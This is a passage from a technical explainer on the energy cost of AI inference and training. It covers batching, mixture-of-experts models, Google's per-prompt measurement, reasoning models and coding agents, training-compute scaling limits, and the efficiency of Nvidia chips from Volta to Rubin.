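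Luo and colleagues also show why batching saves so much energy. As the load rose from 1 to 16 requests a second, the server's output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, but its GPUs' power draw rose only from 662 to 802 watts. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five across a range of models. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token, which limits batch size in services that promise fast answers.

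### Why a wider range of tasks costs more

An ordinary network uses all its weights for every token, whether the question is about tax law or chess. If developers add weights so that the model can cover more subjects, every answer costs more, including answers that have nothing to do with the new subjects. Wider use also tends to mean longer texts, and so larger caches. Ma and Patterson list six trends that make inference harder:

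| Trend | What it involves | What it strains most |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Each token uses a few of many sub-networks | Memory capacity, bandwidth, delay between chips |
| Reasoning | The model writes a long chain of steps before its answer | Memory capacity, bandwidth |
| Images, audio and video | Inputs and outputs are larger than text | Memory capacity, bandwidth |
| Long context | The model works from whole books or code collections | Memory capacity, bandwidth |
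| Retrieval | Software adds documents from a database to the prompt | Memory capacity, bandwidth |
| Diffusion | The model drafts a whole output at once, then refines it in repeated passes | Arithmetic |

Five of the six strain memory, which has improved more slowly than the rest of the hardware. They can also strain the links between chips, since a model that needs more memory has to run on more chips. During decode, those chips exchange small messages very often, so the delay of each message matters more than the link's bandwidth.

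A model needs many weights to cover many subjects, and a mixture of experts lets it use only a fraction of them for each token. This cuts arithmetic sharply but makes batching less effective. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer. If each token uses eight of them, a batch of 100 users sends an average of about three tokens to each expert, so the computer reuses each expert's weights about three times instead of 100.

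Measured energy savings are therefore smaller than the cut in arithmetic. Chung and colleagues compared a model with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for each token, with an ordinary model of 32 billion. The first did about a tenth of the arithmetic but used only 3.6 times less energy per token. A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 22 billion active weights out of 235 billion, used more energy than the 32-billion-weight model because it had to run on more GPUs. It still used far less than an ordinary model of its total size would have.

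When a prompt includes images or video, the bottleneck may lie outside the accelerator. Chung and colleagues found that adding images multiplied energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. In the small model they examined closely, the GPU had spare memory but was held up while the server's CPU cut the video into pieces, a delay that a faster accelerator would not fix.

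The number of passes can affect a diffusion model's energy use more than the number of weights. An image model with 1.5 billion weights used more energy than one with 8.1 billion, largely because it made 50 passes and the other made 28. Generating one video took between 7 and 320 watt-hours (Wh) of GPU energy, depending on the model, the resolution and the number of frames.

### Google's figure for a chat prompt

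In August 2025, Google published the most detailed measurement of the energy used by a commercial service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, put the energy use of the median text prompt to the Gemini app at 0.24 Wh, or 864 joules. They identified all the models behind the app, including small ones that sort and route prompts, and recorded the power drawn by the machines running them. They then divided the energy by the number of prompts.

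| Part of the 0.24 Wh | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and their memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 |

The figure leaves out training, the user's device and the network that carries the prompt. Elsworth and colleagues would have got 0.10 Wh if they had counted only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, which is in effect what a laboratory benchmark does.

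To get the median of 0.24 Wh, Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a few prompts, with very long texts or sent to little-used models, take a disproportionate share of the energy. For the same reason, multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts doesn't give the app's total energy use.

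The method also affects how to interpret the reported 33-fold fall in energy per prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Google's efficiency measures included training smaller models to imitate larger ones. If the middle prompt moved from a large model to a small one during the year, the median would have dropped suddenly, even if long and difficult prompts still used almost as much energy as before.

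Other estimates for short chats are similar. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large open models on busy servers, with half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The paper comes from Microsoft, which like Google has an interest in low figures, but independent measurements of open models broadly support the paper's estimates. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

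Older estimates were often around ten times higher, and much of the difference comes from leaving out batching. Oviedo and colleagues list two measurements of the same 70-billion-weight model using 16-bit numbers. The model used 1.72 Wh per query without batching and 0.08 Wh under realistic load.

### Reasoning models

Chung and colleagues found that a reasoning model's answer to a hard problem took 25 times as much GPU energy as a chat reply, 4,625 joules against 184. The reasoning answers were about ten times as long, and each token took more energy because longer caches left room for fewer users at once. For example, on one B200, a 32-billion-weight model that can do both could handle 512 chats at once but only 128 reasoning problems. Its energy per token doubled, from 0.151 joules for chats to 0.312 for reasoning problems.

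Much of that factor of 25 comes from the difficulty of the problems. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared models on the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning multiplied GPU energy by about 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points. The score fell in 8 of 44 comparisons, often because the model reached the length limit before answering.

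Yang and Armour also let four models write up to 128,000 tokens. The last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first. As the caches filled the memory, the number of answers in progress fell to between 19 and 37 percent of its starting level, while GPU power stayed at 78 percent or more. The worked example predicts this effect of shrinking batches.

Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that energy per token differed by less than 1 percent with reasoning on or off when they ran one problem at a time. For a single user with a fairly short text, reading the weights takes far more energy than reading the cache, so a longer cache makes little difference. Conditions in a busy commercial service are closer to those in Yang and Armour's tests.

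A small share of long answers can more than double a service's energy use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.9 Wh for a query with a median answer of 5,000 tokens. In their model, a service handling a billion short queries a day uses about 0.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh), which rises to 1.7 GWh if a tenth of the queries become long ones. The higher figure is probably still too low, because they assumed that the server doesn't slow down as the answer gets longer.

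### Agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, and each step sends the whole history back to the model. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final text is 100,000 tokens long, but the model's inputs over all the steps total about 2.5 million tokens.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chats about code, mostly as input. One run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run at the same task. Accuracy peaked in runs of middling cost, and in the most expensive runs agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

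Direct energy measurements of agents are still rare, and *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes the subject as "largely unexplored". In one of them, Luo and colleagues found that their server used an average of 0.83 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per task on 50 software-repair tasks, about 3,500 times Google's figure for a chat prompt.

That comparison exaggerates how much energy agents use, because the server worked for one agent at a time. It used 63 times as much energy per output token as it did when busy with chats. The paper's maths test suggests that the lack of batching accounts for a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of two comes from the growing context and the time spent running commands, when the GPUs were almost idle but the rest of the server was not. A company serving many agents at once could avoid much of this extra energy use.

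Only estimates exist for the energy use of commercial agents. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), Zeke Hausfather examined eight weeks of logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. Hausfather estimates that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. A median session used about 600 Wh. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) used a similar method and estimated 41 Wh for a median session, but its sessions were much shorter, with 24 calls compared with more than a hundred in Hausfather's.

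These estimates use exact token counts but only approximate figures for the energy per token. Hausfather's main conversion factors come from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, and Anthropic has published no figures to check them against. The most important assumption is that when the model rereads a token it has already processed from the cache, this takes 10 percent of the energy of processing a new one. Such cached tokens made up 96 percent of the total. Hausfather chose 10 percent because AI companies charge about 10 percent of the new-token price for them.

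The worked example gives this assumption some support. An average call in Hausfather's logs had roughly 220,000 tokens of context and 900 tokens of output. In the example, using a cache of that size to generate 900 tokens takes about 6 percent of the energy needed to reprocess the whole context. That is below 10 percent but well within the 1 to 25 percent range that Hausfather considered.

### Software that reduces the cost

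Some remedies make the cache smaller. The model in the worked example already uses one, sharing 8 sets of keys and values among its 64 query heads. If each query head had its own set, a 100,000-token cache would take up 131 gigabytes instead of 16. Storing each entry in four bits instead of eight would halve the 16-gigabyte cache to 8 gigabytes and its energy use to 0.2 joules per token. Oviedo and colleagues cite speed gains of 2 to 15 times from methods of compressing and managing caches.

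Sparse attention keeps the whole cache in memory but reads only part of it. If each new token used the 2,000 most relevant of 100,000 earlier tokens, the energy for reading in the example would fall from 0.39 joules to 0.008, plus the energy needed to find those tokens. Other designs read only recent text or condense the past into a summary of fixed size. One model of this type, MiniMax-M1, uses a quarter of the arithmetic of DeepSeek-R1 to write 100,000 tokens. With these methods, the model may miss a detail it later needs.

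Another method is to predict several tokens at once. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would read a prompt. If each pass produces three tokens, the computer reads both the weights and the cache a third as often per token. Speculative decoding is especially useful for long texts, where batching can't spread the cache reads across requests. Wrong guesses waste some arithmetic, but the arithmetic circuits often have spare capacity during decode. Oviedo and colleagues cite speed gains of two to three times.

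These are gains in speed or arithmetic, and they cut energy use by the same factor only if the machine's power stays the same. For smaller weights, researchers have measured energy directly. Yang and Armour found that going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights cut GPU energy by 27 percent, with almost no change in scores. The saving depends on large batches. In Chung and colleagues' tests with 8 to 16 users, the 8-bit versions used 13 to 56 percent more energy, partly because converting between number formats takes extra work.

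Skipping reasoning where it adds little also saves energy. In each of the three size classes that Yang and Armour tested, at least one model without reasoning scored within five points of the best while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. Services can also send easy questions to small models.

Oviedo and colleagues expect better models, software and hardware together to cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. In their model, even a 1.5- to 3-fold efficiency gain reduces the daily energy use of the service with one long query in ten from 1.7 to 0.8 GWh. Agents would be harder to offset. If one in a hundred of those billion daily queries were an agent prompt like those Hausfather describes, using 150 Wh each, they would add 1.5 GWh a day, about twice what all the short queries use.

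## A training run spread over thousands of chips

Training a language model resembles prefill, but the computer processes millions of tokens together. The energy for training therefore depends mainly on how much arithmetic the run needs and how fully it uses its chips.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers usually call weights "parameters" when they count them. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. It then works backwards through the network to find how a change in each parameter would have affected the error. Every matrix multiplication on the way forward requires two of the same size on the way back, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights, which adds 4 FLOP. For $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total computation is

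$$C \approx 6ND$$

In a mixture of experts, $N$ counts only the active parameters. The formula leaves out the comparison of each token with earlier ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, note that this usually adds little, because most of training uses fairly short texts.

Training the same model on ten times as much text takes ten times the computation. But a model of fixed size gains less and less from extra text, so developers usually enlarge the model too. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, used training runs of many sizes to find the best way to divide a given amount of computation. The best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting $N = D/20$ gives

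$$C \approx 0.3\,D^2$$

Ten times the data then means a hundred times the computation.

### The energy of a run

Take a model with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text. Training it needs $6 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Suppose each chip can do $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, reaches 40 percent of that on average, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. These figures roughly describe Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The energy is

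$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}} \times 1{,}400\ \text{W} = 4.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{J} \approx 117\ \text{GWh}$$

Spread over 90 days, that is 54 megawatts.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which many developers use in 2026, can do about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The table assumes the same 40 percent utilization and a total of 2 kilowatts per chip.

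| | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 10 trillion parameters, 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Older chips needed for a 90-day run | 38,600 | 3.9 million |
| Energy with older chips | 117 GWh | 11,700 GWh |
| Power with older chips | 54 MW | 5.4 GW |
| Blackwell chips needed for a 90-day run | 15,400 | 1.5 million |
| Energy with Blackwell chips | 67 GWh | 6,700 GWh |
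| Power with Blackwell chips | 31 MW | 3.1 GW |

The newer chip cuts the energy by a factor of 1.75, while the larger run multiplies it by 100. Switching to 8-bit numbers would also roughly halve the energy if the chips stayed as busy.

The assumed utilization may be too high. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for this kind of training when it estimates costs. At 20 percent, the smaller run on older chips would use up to 233 GWh, because a chip waiting for data still draws much of its power.

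### What more computation buys

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The Chinchilla law describes it as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the reducible loss. When both exponents are about one third and $N$ and $D$ each grow as the square root of computation, the reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$. Halving it takes $2^6 = 64$ times the computation, with eight times the parameters and eight times the data. On the older chips in the example, that would raise the energy from 117 to about 7,500 GWh.

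This result depends heavily on the exponent. A value of 0.15 instead of 1/6 would raise the factor from 64 to about 100, and 0.18 would lower it to 47. Halving the reducible loss also doesn't mean doubling a model's abilities, and better training methods can reach the same loss with less computation.

The earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model and increasing data only as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. Under that rule, a training run with about 5,000 times the computation would have used only ten times the data.

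Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) have since corrected the Chinchilla law too, in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed the data from the original paper's graphs and found that one of its three estimates did not fit. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published values biased predictions further. The corrected fit agreed with the other two estimates, which supports growing the model and its training data together.

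*Skaling* (2026) modifies the scaling law to let the effects of model size and data depend on each other. On one large collection of training runs, its errors when predicting larger models were about a third of the Chinchilla form's. But its errors were hardly smaller than the Chinchilla form's for runs far outside the fitted range, where developers most need forecasts.

Many developers train a smaller model on more text than is optimal under the scaling law, because a smaller model costs less to run. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) finds that, as computation grows, the loss of these models falls at the same rate as that of optimally trained models, but from a higher starting level.

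### Dividing the work among chips

A training run needs several ways to divide its work. In data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After each batch, the groups combine their calculated changes so that all copies stay the same. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among chips, which must exchange partial results several times in every layer. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips and passes the text from one chip to the next, as on an assembly line. Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

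Pipelines leave chips idle at the start and end of each batch. With $p$ stages and a batch divided into $m$ pieces, the idle fraction in a simple schedule is

$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}$$

With 100 pipeline stages and a batch split into 400 pieces, chips are idle about 20 percent of the time. Newer schedules can remove almost all of this by postponing some of the work on the weights until a chip would otherwise be waiting.

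The run in the worked example could split each matrix among 64 chips, divide the layers into 100 stages, and keep six copies of the model, using 38,400 chips in all. One update on a batch of 4 million tokens would take about 84 megajoules. If the model has 100 layers of the kind Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe, their formulas imply that the chips exchange about $2.9 \times 10^{16}$ bits during that update, nearly all of it for tensor parallelism. Even at 20 picojoules per bit, several times the energy of reading a bit from HBM, this exchange would take about 0.6 megajoules, less than 1 percent of the total.

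Sending data between chips takes little of the energy in a large training run. The chips use more than that while they wait for data.

### Where data movement slows training

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month run could get before this waiting became a serious problem. Adding chips leaves each chip with smaller pieces of the matrices, so it reuses each number less often. On an H100 with 8-bit numbers, a square matrix needs about 900 rows and columns for memory to keep up with arithmetic, and with smaller pieces the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time.

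Larger batches would give each chip more to do, but they help only up to a point. Each update uses the average of what the model learns from all the text in a batch. Once that average is accurate enough, adding more text barely improves the update. Researchers call this point the critical batch size. Beyond it, a run needs more tokens, and so more energy, to reach the same loss.

The baseline model assumes 20 tokens per parameter, network depth that grows roughly as $N^{0.27}$, and batch size that grows only as $C^{1/6}$. The eight chips in each server exchange data over fast links called NVLink, and a slower network called InfiniBand connects the servers. The model also assumes, optimistically, that chips never fail and that work spreads evenly among experts.

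Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the slowdown as the point where utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s, it begins at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP for an ordinary neural network and $7 \times 10^{28}$ for a mixture of experts. For the older A100, the threshold for ordinary neural networks is slightly higher, at $3 \times 10^{28}$. The H100 does arithmetic about three times as fast as the A100, but its memory and network are only about twice as fast.

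A more distant limit comes from latency, the delay before a message or calculation finishes, however much bandwidth is available. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it. A network with 100 layers of two matrices each, worked through forwards and backwards, then needs at least

$$100 \times 2 \times 2 \times 9\ \text{microseconds} = 3.6\ \text{milliseconds}$$

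for one update. At most about 2.2 billion updates fit into 90 days, because each has to wait for the one before. With 4 million tokens in a batch, that makes about $8.6 \times 10^{15}$ tokens and, at 20 tokens per parameter, 430 trillion parameters. Training such a model takes about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. A larger run could not finish in three months, however many chips it used. Latency would already start to lower utilization at about a ninth of that size.

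### Ways past the limits

Better links help most when they improve both bandwidth and latency. Larger batches could help more than either. These are the points at which an ordinary network on H100s would start to slow down:

| Change | Slowdown begins at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
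| Shorter delays and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size growing as $C^{0.33}$ | 3 × 10³³ |

The last row uses a growth rate that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call it "rather optimistic", partly because many of DeepSeek's models had trained on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law. The baseline comes from a theoretical argument that the critical batch size grows as the reducible loss falls.

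Measurements since then point to a rate between the two. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit in which the critical batch size grows as $D^{0.47}$ and barely depends on the number of parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that it depends mainly on the amount of data. If data grows as the square root of computation, the critical batch size grows as about $C^{0.24}$. Extending the fit to 20 trillion tokens of data gives a batch of about 40 million tokens, ten times that used in the latency calculation. Since the largest possible run grows with the square of batch size, this would raise the latency barrier a hundredfold.

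But the fit comes from a model with only 302 million parameters. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size throughout the training of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In both, it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. If it also levels off early in much larger runs, the extrapolation to 40 million tokens is too high. The researchers also trained the smaller model to a slightly lower loss with 43 percent fewer updates by starting with small batches and enlarging them later.

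Wider networks with fewer layers would also reduce the number of steps that have to happen in order, but researchers know little about how much this would reduce performance. A simpler option is to train for longer. In the simplified formulas behind these limits, the largest possible run grows with the square of its duration, so training for six months instead of three would raise the limit fourfold. Developers have already done this, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs.

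### The largest runs of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest published estimate of training computation, at about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Our World in Data lists this figure, which comes from Epoch AI's database. About half of the notable models in that database, including many of the newest, have no estimate. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model above $10^{26}$ FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

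Astra's training used more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). With the Blackwell figures from the worked example, 100,000 chips would need 109 days and about 520 GWh, an average of 200 megawatts, to do $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. OpenAI has not published the actual energy use, which could be much lower if the training used 8-bit arithmetic. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar estimate for other leading models: 300 megawatts of chips doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization would deliver $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in three months.

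Astra's run was about a twentieth of the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline predicts a slowdown. If the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they will reach that size in about two years. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong discussion, also forecasts runs of $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 2028, but with only about a quarter of the text they would need.

The hardware has changed since 2024, however. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Astra trained on systems that connect GPUs by NVLink in groups of 72 instead of eight. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula, this raises the limit about 13-fold, to roughly $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, assuming that chips and memory are 2.5 times as fast as before and that the slower links between groups have not improved. Faster links between groups would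 raise the limit further, until latency became the constraint.

Chips and electricity are likely to limit training runs before latency does. A 90-day run of $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP would need about 2.6 million Blackwell chips and 5 gigawatts at 16 bits. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and computing power equal to 700,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. At 40 percent utilization, the whole data centre could do about $2.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days. The 400,000 GPUs that OpenAI plans to bring online next could do about $3 \times 10^{27}$ if they are Blackwells. A run of $10^{30}$ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so money could also stop the growth of training runs well before latency does.

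How well the largest clusters keep their chips busy is mostly unknown outside the companies that run them. Public tests are much smaller. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed, Nvidia's largest entry used 10,240 GPUs, as Schilling reports in *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

### When training means writing text

The calculations so far cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The improved model then writes a new set of answers.

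This makes part of training as inefficient as decode. *SortedRL* (2026) likewise names HBM bandwidth as the main limit. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier measurements in which writing answers took about 70 to over 90 percent of the time. In their own smaller test, it took 49 percent, or 58 percent when the answers included longer reasoning.

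Some of this time is wasted. In the simplest arrangement, every chip waits for the longest answer in the batch to finish before the next update can begin. Some common methods also train the model only on differences between the scores of answers to the same problem, so if all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, even though writing them took as much energy as usual.

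Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of training. It took 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in early 2025, or 3.75 percent of what pretraining used, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with model size, from about 20 percent of all training computation for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. Those models are thousands of times smaller than the one in the worked example, so the best share for a leading model could be quite different.

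Counting FLOP understates how much energy reinforcement learning uses. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of only 5 to 20 percent for this stage. If reinforcement learning accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic and runs at 10 percent utilization, while pretraining runs at 30 percent, the two take equal amounts of chip time. They would then use similar amounts of energy, though chips waiting for memory draw somewhat less power.

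Faster decoding helps only with the writing stage. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), speculative decoding made writing 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast but the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast. Another method lets the model start new answers before the last update has finished. This keeps more chips busy, but some answers come from an outdated version of the model, which can make training less effective.

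Reinforcement learning can also let developers improve a model without a larger pretraining run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI expected this decrease to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would use more computation than GPT-4.5. The estimate for Astra confirms this forecast.

### Optical links and training across several sites

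Chips in the same rack can exchange data over copper wires, but at these speeds the signal fades within a few metres. Optical fibre carries it much farther, but converting electricity to light and back takes energy. Since communication takes under 1 percent of the energy in the worked example, more efficient optical links would save little directly. They could save more by giving chips in different racks the bandwidth that chips in one rack have now, which would keep more chips busy. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculations for the H100, this extra bandwidth alone moves the slowdown from $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP.

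Optical links don't remove the latency barrier, because light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, more than half of the 9 microseconds allowed for each matrix multiplication. Chips that share a matrix therefore have to be close together.

Copies of the whole model can be much farther apart, because they exchange data only once per update. In the worked example, an update on a batch of 4 million tokens takes about 1.6 seconds. A thousand kilometres of fibre adds about 5 milliseconds each way, so bandwidth matters more than delay. If two sites each hold half of the copies and use 16-bit numbers, each has to send the other about 2 terabytes per update, or 10 terabits a second. The run with ten times the parameters and data would need a hundred times that rate at the same batch size, because each site would have to send ten times as many numbers per update in a tenth of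 the time.

Developers can reduce data traffic between sites by letting each site train alone for many updates and then averaging the results. Exchanging data once every 100 updates would cut average traffic from 10 terabits a second to 0.1. But each site's copy of the model diverges from the others between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of text.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because the model can write each answer independently of the others. A distant site only has to receive the latest weights and send back finished answers. Using several sites lets a company train a model that needs more power than any one site can supply, though it doesn't reduce the total energy used.

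## Nvidia's AI chips from Volta to Rubin

Nvidia's 2026 AI chips can do about 36 times as much peak arithmetic per joule as its 2017 chips. Much of that gain came from steps that engineers can take only once, such as replacing 16-bit numbers with 4-bit ones. Dettmers concluded in December 2025 that GPUs had stopped improving. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which followed in 2026, are clearly better than their predecessors at answering prompts but only slightly more efficient at training.

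### Peak speed and power

The speeds below are Nvidia's own specifications, in trillions of FLOP per second. The 16-, 8- and 4-bit columns are "dense" figures, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Headline figure | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta, 2017) | 125 | – | – | 125 | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 (Ampere, 2020) | 312 | – | – | 624 | 2.0 | 400 |
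| H100 (Hopper, 2022) | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3,958 | 3.35 | 700 |
| B200 (Blackwell, 2024) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 8 | 1,200 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra, 2025) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 50,000 | 22 | 2,300 |

Press reports give Rubin's power limit as 1,800 or 2,300 watts, depending on the setting, and the table uses the higher one.

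From Ampere to Blackwell, Nvidia's headline speed figures assume sparsity. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip can skip half the multiplications, which usually doubles the quoted speed. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, write that nobody used this feature because developers would have had to prune and retrain their models. Rubin can instead drop two of every four values the network computes as it runs. This needs no retraining, but Nvidia has published no data on how it affects accuracy.

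Mixing headline and dense figures exaggerates progress. A post by vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, puts Rubin's 4-bit speed at five times that of the GB200, Nvidia's system built around the B200. That ratio compares Rubin's headline figure with the B200's dense figure. The ratio is 3.5 when both figures are dense.

Dividing each dense speed by the power gives the peak efficiency:

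| Chip | 16-bit (trillion FLOP per joule) | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory traffic (GB per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.42 | – | – | 3.0 |
| A100 | 0.78 | – | – | 5.1 |
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| B300 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Rubin | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 9.6 |

Energy efficiency at 16 bits rose fivefold from the V100 to the B200 and has fallen slightly since. Nvidia has used the newer chips' extra transistors and power mostly for short number formats. Even in those formats, Dally's small 4-bit test chip did six times as many operations per joule as Rubin, though it ran slowly and had no HBM to power.

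### Where the gain came from

The V100 was the first Nvidia chip with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Its ordinary circuits could do 31.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its tensor cores could do 125 trillion within the same 300 watts. Measured from those ordinary circuits, the gain in peak efficiency up to Rubin is about 145-fold, and it splits into three factors:

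| Source | Gain in peak FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Tensor cores instead of ordinary circuits | 4.0 |
| Finer manufacturing and better circuits, at 16 bits | 4.2 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 8.75 |

Nvidia cannot repeat the first gain, which came from using tensor cores to reduce instruction overhead. In Dally's figures, that overhead is already down to about a fifth of the energy of a matrix instruction, so removing it completely would improve energy efficiency by no more than 27 percent.

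Finer manufacturing improves efficiency repeatedly, but slowly. TSMC's claimed pace of about 15 percent a year would give a factor of 3.5 over nine years, most of the 4.2 in the table. Circuit design must also account for some of the gain, because 16-bit efficiency rose by half from Hopper to Blackwell even though they use nearly the same manufacturing process.

Shorter numbers gave the largest gain, a factor of 8.75. Halving their length twice would multiply speed by four if the chip handled all formats equally well. The rest of the gain comes from Rubin's design, which favours short formats, so it helps only with work that can use them.

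Nvidia has also put more silicon into each package. The machines that print chips can expose only about 860 square millimetres at once, and the V100 already measured 815. Blackwell and Rubin therefore join two large chips in one package. Nvidia can keep adding chips as long as the package can be cooled, but this mainly makes the package faster rather than more efficient, because two chips draw about twice the power of one.

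### Links across the rack

Faster links between chips bring real jobs closer to peak efficiency but do not change the peak itself. The GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin NVL72 systems each link 72 GPUs, compared with eight in a Hopper server.

The larger group matters most for mixture-of-experts models. Suppose each token uses 8 of 256 experts and each GPU serves 100 users. A group of eight GPUs then sends about 25 tokens at a time to each expert, while a group of 72 sends about 225, so the chips use each weight they fetch for nine times as many tokens. Each GPU also stores fewer experts, which leaves more memory for KV caches.

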